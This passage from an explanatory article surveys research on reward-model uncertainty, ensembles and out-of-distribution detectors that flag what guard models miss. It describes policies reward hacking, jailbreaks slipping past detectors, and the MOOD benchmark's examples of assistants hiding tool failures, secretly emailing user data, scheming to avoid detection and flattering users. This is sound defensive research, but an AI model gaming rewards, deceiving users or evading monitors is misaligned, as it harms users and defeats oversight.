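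Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a bad answer at +2 and two score it at −3, while all ten score a good answer at +0.5. The rules then give:

| Rule | Bad answer | Good answer | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.5 | Bad |
| Effective reward, β = 10 | 0.78 | 0.5 | Bad |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.0 | 0.5 | Good |
| Effective reward, β = 1 | −1.42 | 0.5 | Good |
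| Effective reward, β = 0.25 | −2.60 | 0.5 | Good |
| Minimum | −3.0 | 0.5 | Good |

For β = 1, the calculation is −log(0.8e⁻² + 0.2e³) = −log 4.13 = −1.42. The adversary has raised the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to about 97%. Caution reverses the choice when β is below about 5.

The variance penalty can be too large. At β = 0.25, it would subtract twice the variance and give the bad answer a score of −7, which is lower than any of the ten models gave it. Hahami and his co-authors still recommend the penalty as a default because small ensembles provide too little information for anything more refined. They calculate that even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

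Their paper is a derivation with no experiments, and the formula helps only when the models disagree. If all ten models make the same mistake and score the bad answer at +2, the mean and minimum are both 2 and the variance is zero. The effective reward is then 2 for every β, and no rule can prefer the good answer.

### How much ensembles helped in 2023

Coste's team tested ensembles in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They could then optimize answers against the small models and use the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

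With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no sign of overoptimization, meaning the gold score never started to fall as the ensemble's score rose. The mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

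In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The researchers also tracked the ensemble's disagreement during training. With noisy labels and the mean rule, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value as the policy changed. This supports the idea that disagreement rises as answers move away from the preference data. However, on the same prompts, the variance started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. High disagreement may therefore come from inconsistent labels on familiar inputs.

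Eisenstein and his co-authors used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that models with the same pretraining would be too similar, so they pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which sample of the text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source. This produced 25 reward models per task at each size.

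The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples from the training distribution. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Despite their similar accuracy, pairs of models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best, both for Reddit summaries and for the assistant.

Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, but their agreement was misleading. When one of them chose an answer, the others also tended to overrate it, while models with different pretraining seeds scored it much lower. Ensembles with varied pretraining also chose better answers. A larger reward model rated the chosen Reddit summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when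 an ensemble with varied pretraining did. The method of combining the ensemble's scores mattered less than in Coste's experiments, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

Even the most varied ensembles did not prevent some exploits. The policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensembles rewarded these habits, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

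The long summaries show most clearly that reward models can agree even where training data is missing. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but none of the summaries were as long as those the policy ended up writing. Each reward model had learned that longer is better and extended that rule to the policy's summaries, so the models agreed. Eisenstein's team note that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of a gap in the training data, but agreement is only weak evidence that there is no gap.

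More varied ensemble members should help, but changing random seeds adds only limited variety. In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, two copies of one model generalized differently because the researchers had first trained them on documents with different values. Two copies trained on the same documents would probably have learned the same value, so an ensemble of them would not have revealed the ambiguity.

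### Better estimates in 2026

By 2026, researchers had many ways to compute reward uncertainty but had rarely compared them. *RewardUQ* compared four under the same conditions: an ensemble of small heads on one frozen network, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that alter every layer, repeated runs with random parts of a network switched off, and the Bayesian linear head. It trained them on three preference datasets, ranging from 62,000 to 273,000 examples, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers.

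In the comparison, a reward model counts as confident about a pair if the two answers' uncertainty intervals do not overlap. For example, intervals from 1.0 to 2.0 and from −0.5 to 0.5 count as a confident preference, but if the first interval started at 0.4, the two would overlap and the preference would not count as confident. The main score adds points for confident preferences that are right and subtracts points for confident ones that are wrong.

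The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads on one of the datasets. The network's size and initialization mattered more than the method. Methods that left the network frozen did much better if it had already served as a reward model, but most earlier work had used general-purpose networks. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

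Following this advice can make gaps in the training data harder to find. The specialized networks had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, but the Bayesian head computes its uncertainty only from the pairs used to train the head. It may therefore report high uncertainty on an input that the earlier pairs covered well. The score is more accurate, but it is harder to tell which dataset an uncertain input falls outside. *RewardUQ* also does not use the estimates to train a policy, so it does not show which method would best prevent reward hacking.

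In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that predicts several quantiles for each rating, such as the values that the true rating should fall below 10% or 90% of the time. Two of these quantiles form an interval. The researchers adjust the intervals on held-out examples so that about 90% contain the true rating. Answers with wide intervals would then have less influence during reinforcement learning.

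They illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. One answer is short and useful and gets a score of 8. Another is long, repetitive and full of bold text, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 20. A common training method called GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, which is 9 here. It therefore discourages the useful answer and strongly encourages the bad one. Pan's method would multiply each answer's influence by

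signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that answer),

where the noise variance comes from the width of the interval. If the reward model is very unsure of the long answer, this factor is close to zero.

The researchers selected the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the reward model predicted those answers' ratings. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ratings describe how severe a harm is, the mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best competing method and 0.173 for random selection. The researchers' method also had the lowest error on the two other datasets.

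According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments test only its predictions of ratings in existing datasets. Pan's team leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. The test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. An interval may be wide because people rate similar answers differently, and Pan's team acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy moves far from the data.

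*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a small network's prediction error instead of disagreement among reward models. The network is trained to reproduce the internal activations of a fixed reward model on typical answers from the policy. A large error means the answer is probably unlike those the network trained on, so the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward to discourage such answers. Earlier work on reinforcement learning used a similar error as a bonus, to make agents curious about new situations.

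Yu's team tested this on best-of-N sampling with a small Llama model. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and compared accuracy at the best N with accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward with caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
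| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With caution, extra sampling improved performance on GSM8K instead of reducing it. On the other two tests, harder mathematics and a mixture of reasoning tasks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the least unusual answer. This suggests that this reward model was of little use outside familiar problems.

Measuring an answer's distance from typical answers has an advantage when all the reward models make the same mistake, because an answer can be unusual even if every model scores it highly. But Yu's method defines "typical" by what the policy usually writes, which is only a stand-in for the answers that annotators compared. If the policy normally complies with a disguised harmful request, a refusal is unusual, and the method could penalize it.

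### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Lowering an uncertain score prevents some mistakes, but it does not show which answer is right. Xu's team instead sends uncertain pairs to a stronger model. Their pairwise reward model is based on Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on fewer than 7,000 human comparisons. When its uncertainty u exceeds a threshold, the system uses DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to compare the answers.

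A stronger judge will improve the results no matter which pairs it sees, so the researchers also sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs to test whether selecting pairs by uncertainty helped. They used RewardBench and a second test, RM-Bench, which contains answers whose style is designed to mislead. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the combined system preferred the better answer.

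| Test | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench, all | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench, all | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench, all | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RewardBench, safety only | 24.1% | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| RewardBench, safety only | 42.5% | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| RM-Bench, safety only | 26.7% | 92.6 | 91.3 |
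| RM-Bench, safety only | 44.1% | 92.7 | 91.6 |

The reward model alone scored 87.3 on RewardBench and 68.0 on RM-Bench, and the judge alone scored 92.3 and 88.1. The system therefore gained most of the benefit of asking the judge about every RewardBench pair by asking about only the most uncertain 42.5%.

The judge spends longer on the uncertain pairs, which tend to be harder, so an equal number of calls doesn't take equal time. But the advantage also holds when the time is equal. On RewardBench, judging 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%, while judging 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

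The safety results are less encouraging. On RewardBench, choosing pairs at random did better than choosing them by uncertainty at both of the larger budgets, while on RM-Bench choosing by uncertainty kept a small advantage. The reward model alone was already within two points of the judge on safety, so there was little to gain on either benchmark, and differences this small may be partly chance. Still, the overall results depend heavily on mathematics, code and difficult chat questions, so they are weak evidence that uncertainty can find the safety judgements a reward model gets wrong.

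The researchers then used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a strong model compares answers to difficult requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge. It rose to 29.8% when the judge evaluated the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it evaluated a random 17.5%. The improvement is small. Xu and his co-authors suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to human annotators, whose answers would become new preference data. This would help fill the gaps in the training data that the uncertainty signal reveals.

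### What live use would require

Almost all of this work uses uncertainty while training a policy or choosing between its answers. To use uncertainty on live inputs, a developer would have to keep the reward model running after training.

The amount of computation is manageable. A Gaussian-process head needs one extra pass for each comparison, Yu's method adds two passes to the one that computes the reward, and an ensemble of five full models needs five. Timing is a bigger limitation because these models score a prompt together with an answer. The policy therefore has to write the answer before the system can decide whether to withhold it. For an agent, the system would have to check each proposed action before it took effect. If the annotators compared only chat answers, the reward model might be uncertain about nearly every action, and its uncertainty would be useless as a warning until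 the developer had collected comparisons of actions.

A live monitor that applies a single threshold to all users also needs uncertainties that are comparable across prompts. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because all the candidates answer one prompt and share whatever constant the reward model adds. A pairwise reward model could address the problem by comparing the policy's proposed answer with a standard refusal. For the enciphered question about a burglar alarm, high uncertainty in that comparison would suggest that the preference data did not establish whether to help. This is close to what the policy's own token probabilities could not show. None of the experiments described here has tested this comparison.

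The same ensemble should probably not both train the policy and monitor it. A policy trained with a penalty for disagreement learns to write answers on which the ensemble agrees. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, the ensemble's variance rose by only about 20% under such a penalty, compared with 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward. Some of that difference reflects better behaviour, but the members probably agree on the errors that remain, so the ensemble will miss them again in live use. A fresh ensemble with different pretraining would have a better chance of catching them, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that it can still share errors that come from the preference data.

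Finally, a reward model's uncertainty reflects the comparisons it was trained on, which are only one part of safety training. It may be uncertain about an input that the policy learned to handle from written examples outside the reward model's training data. Conversely, the preference data may clearly favour a refusal, but reinforcement learning may have included too few similar prompts for the policy to learn to refuse. The reward model's uncertainty would then be low even though the policy responds wrongly, so a monitor should check the reward score as well as the uncertainty. Developers can also apply ensemble methods to models closer to the decision, as Feng and colleagues do with guard models, or require several policies to agree before acting.

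## Can a separate detector flag what the safety data left out?

A guard model learns from conversations labelled safe or unsafe, so, like the policy it monitors, it may be confidently wrong about a conversation unlike its training data. A developer can add an out-of-distribution detector and flag any conversation that the guard model rates as harmful or the detector rates as unusual. This helps only if the detector flags the harmful conversations that the guard model misses.

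### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

To build a detector, a developer fine-tunes a language model on safe conversations until it predicts them well. Perplexity rises as the model gives a conversation's tokens lower probabilities. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of 1/2, and 10 if every token gets 1/10. A high perplexity suggests that a new conversation is unlike the safe ones.

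Because the formula averages over tokens, a short strange passage in a long ordinary text can have little effect on the perplexity. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. If two of them drop to 0.001, the perplexity only rises from 2 to about 2.3. If fifty of them drop to 0.1 instead, it rises to about 4.5, although each of those fifty tokens is less surprising than the two in the first case.

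The other common detector uses a network's activations. The developer records the activations z for many safe conversations and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)).

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Safe conversations with a high value on one then usually have a high value on the other. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 units from the mean in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second distance is larger because safe conversations rarely combine a high value on one activation with a low value on the other, even though neither value is odd by itself. The choice of distance can greatly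 affect detection. When *Trust The Typical* compared 2,000 toxic texts with 10,000 safe ones, straight-line distance gave an AUROC of 0.73 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.94.

### A benchmark with deliberate gaps

Testing a monitor on unfamiliar failures is hard because existing guard models were trained on very large safety datasets. A researcher would have to find kinds of failure that don't appear in any of this data. Developers would then probably train the next generation of models on those failures, which would make the test obsolete.

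Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own monitors, called guard models, on data that deliberately left out certain known failures. They released their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), in May 2026. The training data contained 85,164 conversations, with prompts from a public collection of requests to an AI assistant. A language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each response actually was.

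Seven types of failure appear only in the test data. Four involve unusual prompts: jailbreaks, conversations in which the assistant hides that a tool is missing or has failed, conversations in which it secretly uses a tool, and programming questions that it answers with insecure code. In one example, a tool for creating playlists returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In another, the user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's data and conversation log before it answers. The other three types pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, in which the assistant schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control what the user does.

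The researchers also had a language model search samples of the training data for these failures. It usually found matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false positives.

For each monitor, they set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data. They combined the guard model with a detector by adding the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

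The multiplier λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances in MOOD typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. With λ = 0.1, two conversations that both have a guard score of −3 but have distances of 60 and 95 would get combined scores of 3 and 6.5, so a threshold of 5 would flag only the second. Feng's team chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They did not use the seven held-out types to choose it, because a real developer would have no examples of an unforeseen failure.

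### What the detectors added

The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test conversations | Guard model | Ensemble of five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Concealed tool errors | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
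| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

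Feng's team report the average of all eight rows, including the one for familiar unsafe conversations. Without that row, every average drops by six to eight points, but the detectors' advantage stays about the same.

Most of the improvement came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. The guard model with both detectors caught only about a dozen of 1,998 conversations with insecure code and about ten of 1,458 with concealed tool errors. These monitors were trained on narrow data, so the figures are weak evidence of a commercial guard model's absolute recall, but they show how much a detector can add when the training data has a gap.

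The ensemble, which used the highest of its five members' scores, did slightly worse than a single guard model. Taking the highest score lets any one member flag a conversation, but it also raises the scores of harmless conversations, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. The members' scores were highly correlated, much like those of the reward models that shared their pretraining. If the members seldom disagree, the ensemble catches too few extra conversations to make up for the higher threshold. An ensemble based on Qwen2.5 7B did gain 1.5 points over its single guard model, much less than the 6.8 points from adding both detectors.

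The detectors also helped most of the other models. With both detectors, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The exception was the largest Gemma model, Gemma 2 27B, for which the two detectors together added only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit it.

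### Why code and tool errors slipped through

Perplexity works best when a large share of the tokens is surprising. In sycophantic replies, many flattering words in a row have a low probability. A conversation about a failed tool consists mostly of routine text, and the false claim of success is also a normal sentence, so the average perplexity doesn't reveal the problem.

To understand the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues projected the activations of a Qwen2.5 32B guard model onto two dimensions. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell along it too, so Mahalanobis distance added little. Code and tool conversations lay farther from the line, and their relative improvement was much larger. That comparison is misleading, however, because recall on insecure code started at 0% and rose only to 3.2%,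 while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

A network's activations may also fail to separate things that look very different to a person. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect pictures of dogs. It scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The classifier could tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its activations for cats and dogs were similar.

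Even when a network represents the relevant difference, the distance also depends on all its other features, which can mask the useful ones. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images were worse for others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

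These experiments used image classifiers, but both problems fit the MOOD results. Training a guard model to recognize harmful chat does little to make it represent whether a program is secure. The original pretrained model probably represents more about code, yet measuring distance in its activations gave an average recall of only 39.4%, compared with 44.8% for the guard model's activations. Feng's team attribute the difference to the guard model's training, which concentrates information about safety in the activations at the last token. That makes the detector more useful overall, but it also means the detector may miss the same things as the guard model.

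### Would more varied safety data work better?

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. To see whether variety alone would solve the problem, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out failure types to the training data and tested the guard models on the rest.

They trained six guard models, each with one additional failure type, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. They compared this with a single guard model trained on all six additional types. Both approaches benefit if one of the six types resembles the type being tested, so a clear advantage for the single model would suggest that variety itself helps.

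With Gemma 2 9B, recall on scheming was 58% in the first arrangement and 82% in the second, and recall on hidden tool use rose from 24% to 41%. But recall on jailbreaks fell from 69% to 61%, and recall on sycophancy hardly changed. Recall on insecure code stayed below 2% even after training on all six other types. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone. Their comparison slightly understates the value of variety, though, because each of the six guard models was allowed 1% false positives, so together they could have flagged up to 6% of harmless conversations.

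The single, broadly trained guard model had an average recall of 51.8% across the seven types, compared with 39.2% for the narrowly trained one with both detectors. Some of this advantage came from similarities between the test sets, since adding only examples of hidden tool use raised recall on concealed tool errors from 0.6% to 28.4%. Still, a developer who can think of failures close to the one that matters will probably gain more from collecting examples of them than from adding a detector. The detector is for cases that nobody thought of, and it needs no harmful examples.

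### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the training data. To test unfamiliar but harmless input, Feng's team machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with the perplexity detector and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector. At the same threshold, the Mahalanobis combination caught only 1.8% of the insecure code.

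Including 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data used to fit the detector lowered the false positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where the safe data barely vary. For example, if 40,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, a Swahili conversation one unit from the mean has a distance of 100 in that direction. Adding 20 such conversations raises the standard deviation to about 0.024, which cuts the distance to about 41.

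The correction is easy once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. But the remaining 7.6% is still well above 1%, and someone would have to repeat the work for every other language or file format missing from the safe data. The detector would also be less likely to flag harmful Swahili conversations, because they would look more familiar too. The guard model would have to recognize them, and its perfect record on harmless Swahili does not show that it can.

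A prompted language model caused fewer false alarms. Feng's team asked an instruction-tuned model to rate its own certainty about whether a conversation followed a set of written principles. By itself, the score had an average recall of only 10.3% with Gemma 2 9B, and zero with several other models. Combined with the guard model, it raised average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%, about a third of the improvement from both detectors. It flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, with hardly any of the detectors' false alarms on Swahili.

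### Must harmful prompts be unusual?

*Trust The Typical* uses no guard model. Its method, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and treats anything sufficiently unlike them as a threat. Three existing models first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

T3 then draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and, if so, how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by the distance to its nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, and counts the safe prompts inside. This gives four numbers for each of the three embedding models, or twelve in total. A statistical model fitted to the values for safe prompts combines the twelve numbers into one score. A prompt's score can change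 with the batch it is tested in, because the ball around it depends on the other prompts. This might matter when harmful prompts are rare.

The table gives results for one version of T3 and the lowest false positive rate among the other methods in the same comparison, all at 95% recall.

| Harmful test set | T3 AUROC | T3 false positives | Lowest rate among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
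| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.99 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.97 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.96 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.81 | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (safety edge cases) | 0.58 | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 does far better than the other methods on most of the toxicity tests. But it would have to flag more than half of harmless prompts to catch 95% of harmful ones on HarmBench, and it is only slightly better than chance on XSTest.

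The method assumes that harmful prompts must differ from ordinary language. The toxicity results support this less than they appear to, because the harmful texts were online posts and comments, while the harmless ones were instructions and questions for an AI assistant. A friendly post about football would also differ from an instruction to an assistant. To separate harm from style, the test would need harmless posts from the same websites.

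Harmful and harmless instructions can differ in superficial ways. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases could distinguish standard harmful datasets from ordinary ones with 84% to 100% accuracy, and usually more than 95%. The ordinary datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, two of the three sources of T3's safe prompts.

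They then examined probes trained on a language model's activations. They had another model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, correctly classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When they changed the phrasing as well, it correctly classified 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned how AdvBench prompts are written. Wang and colleagues did not test T3, but a detector can also reach a high AUROC on these datasets by learning how the prompts are written.

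T3's results in other languages raise a similar doubt. T3 was trained on English text and kept an AUROC above 0.95 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. The paper concludes that harmful content has a geometric signature common to all of them, but its general description suggests that the harmless prompts in this test were still in English. If so, T3 could have done equally well by detecting the language. A detector that relied on language would also flag harmless conversations in other languages, such as the Swahili ones in MOOD.

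Two further experiments in *Trust The Typical* test the premise more directly. One used HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 detected these with an AUROC of 0.98, so some attempts to sound innocent are themselves unusual. The other used preferred responses as the safe texts and rejected responses from the same conversations as the harmful ones. The two were often nearly identical, and no method did significantly better than chance. *Trust The Typical* attributes this result to the safe examples, many of which contained profanity, and recommends choosing the safe data carefully. But careful selection cannot help when a harmful request is phrased like an everyday one, and for those cases the paper recommends adding a method that reasons about intent.

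### High AUROC, low recall

The gap between a detector's AUROC and its performance at a usable threshold, already visible with CIDER, can be extreme. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 6%. The detector then has an AUROC of 0.94, but it catches no attacks at a 5% false positive rate and all of them at 7%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a real case much like this. They tested four detectors that use a language model's activations or gradients, along with a perplexity detector, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks. One family adds a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. On Llama 2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for this family, but its recall rose from 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% to 100% at 7.6%.

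The four internal detectors reached an average AUROC as high as 0.96, but at a false positive rate of 1%, none averaged more than 42% recall on any of the chat models. The perplexity detector caught every suffix attack on three of the four models because the suffixes are strange strings of text. But its average recall across all twelve families was only 9% to 17%, since fluent jailbreaks gave it little to detect. None of the attackers had adapted their prompts to the detectors, so recall could be lower against attackers who do.

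Thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Dolly's tidy instructions scored lower than real traffic. MOOD and *Trust The Typical* both measure false positives on held-out data similar to their detectors' training data, so their false positive rates could also rise on real traffic.

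### Learning from flagged prompts

A monitor can be retrained as real inputs change. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses unusual prompts as new training data. The work grew out of a collaboration with the toll-road company Transurban, which had replaced its menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model. In a preliminary test, the guard model LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64.

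AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier based on GPT-2. It calculates a separate mean for the activations of safe and unsafe training prompts, with one covariance matrix for both, and measures the distance from a new prompt to each mean:

d(x) = min(D_safe(x), D_unsafe(x)).

If even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, set at the 99th percentile of the training distances, the prompt is unlike both groups. Unlike in T3, ordinary unsafe prompts therefore don't count as novel. In a test on 1,050 prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks. Of all the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%.

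The jailbreaks were less novel than this suggests. The researchers had used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to train AdaptiveGuard to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text. They had also removed every ordinary training prompt of 100 characters or more, to match the length of typical customer questions. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a long story or set of instructions, so AdaptiveGuard may have detected some of them by length alone.

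Each flagged prompt then triggers a small update to the classifier, using a method called LoRA that leaves the original parameters fixed. AdaptiveGuard typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance on a new kind of attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts (an average of precision and recall) stayed at about 85%. The advantage of combining detection with learning is that, after a few examples, the classifier classifies the new attack as unsafe instead of only flagging it as unfamiliar.

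Updating a detector to catch one attack can make it worse at catching others, however. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's reference prompts with ones resembling the suffix attack, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama 3, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall fell from 44% to 32% on the suffix attack and from 47% to 10% on the others. MTK works differently from AdaptiveGuard, but a developer who updates any monitor should test it again on old attacks as well as new ones.

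The researchers also updated AdaptiveGuard using only prompts they knew to be jailbreaks. In live use, some flagged prompts would be harmless, and someone would have to separate them from the attacks. Otherwise the classifier might learn to block harmless kinds of prompts, such as all those written in Swahili.

### Fewer than one true case in 200 flags

How much sorting this requires depends mainly on how rare harmful prompts are. If a fraction p of prompts is harmful, the share of flags that are true cases is

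p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000, or 100 in total, is harmful. With MOOD's best average recall, 45.7%, the monitor would catch about 46 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 9,999 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 220 would be for a harmful prompt. If a person took one minute to check each flag, finding those 46 prompts would take about 167 hours.

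The guard model alone would catch about 39 harmful prompts and raise as many false alarms as the two detectors together, so using both would catch seven more without adding to the reviewers' work. But this assumes that all the harmless prompts resemble the training data. If 1% of them were in Swahili, and the detector had never seen Swahili, false alarms would nearly double and only about one flag in 430 would be a harmful prompt.

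A stricter threshold reduces the workload but also removes most of the detectors' advantage. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 35.5% with both detectors and 33.7% for the guard model alone. About one flag in 142 would then be a true case with the detectors, and one in 149 without them.

The same arithmetic makes it risky for the system to learn automatically from the prompts it flags. At AdaptiveGuard's measured recall and a false positive rate of 3.5%, about one flagged prompt in 370 would be a jailbreak. If the system treated every flagged prompt as an attack, nearly all of its new training examples would be mislabeled.

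## What do selective and conformal prediction guarantee on familiar inputs?

A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts in one sample may flag a larger share in the next. Selective prediction and conformal prediction are statistical methods for choosing thresholds, and some versions guarantee a limit on errors. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works, but only if new inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Different methods limit different kinds of error.

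### Trading answers for accuracy

A selective predictor combines a model that produces answers with a rule that decides whether to give them. The answer rate, which researchers in this field call coverage, is the share of inputs on which the system answers. The selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

selective risk = P(the system answers and is wrong) / P(the system answers).

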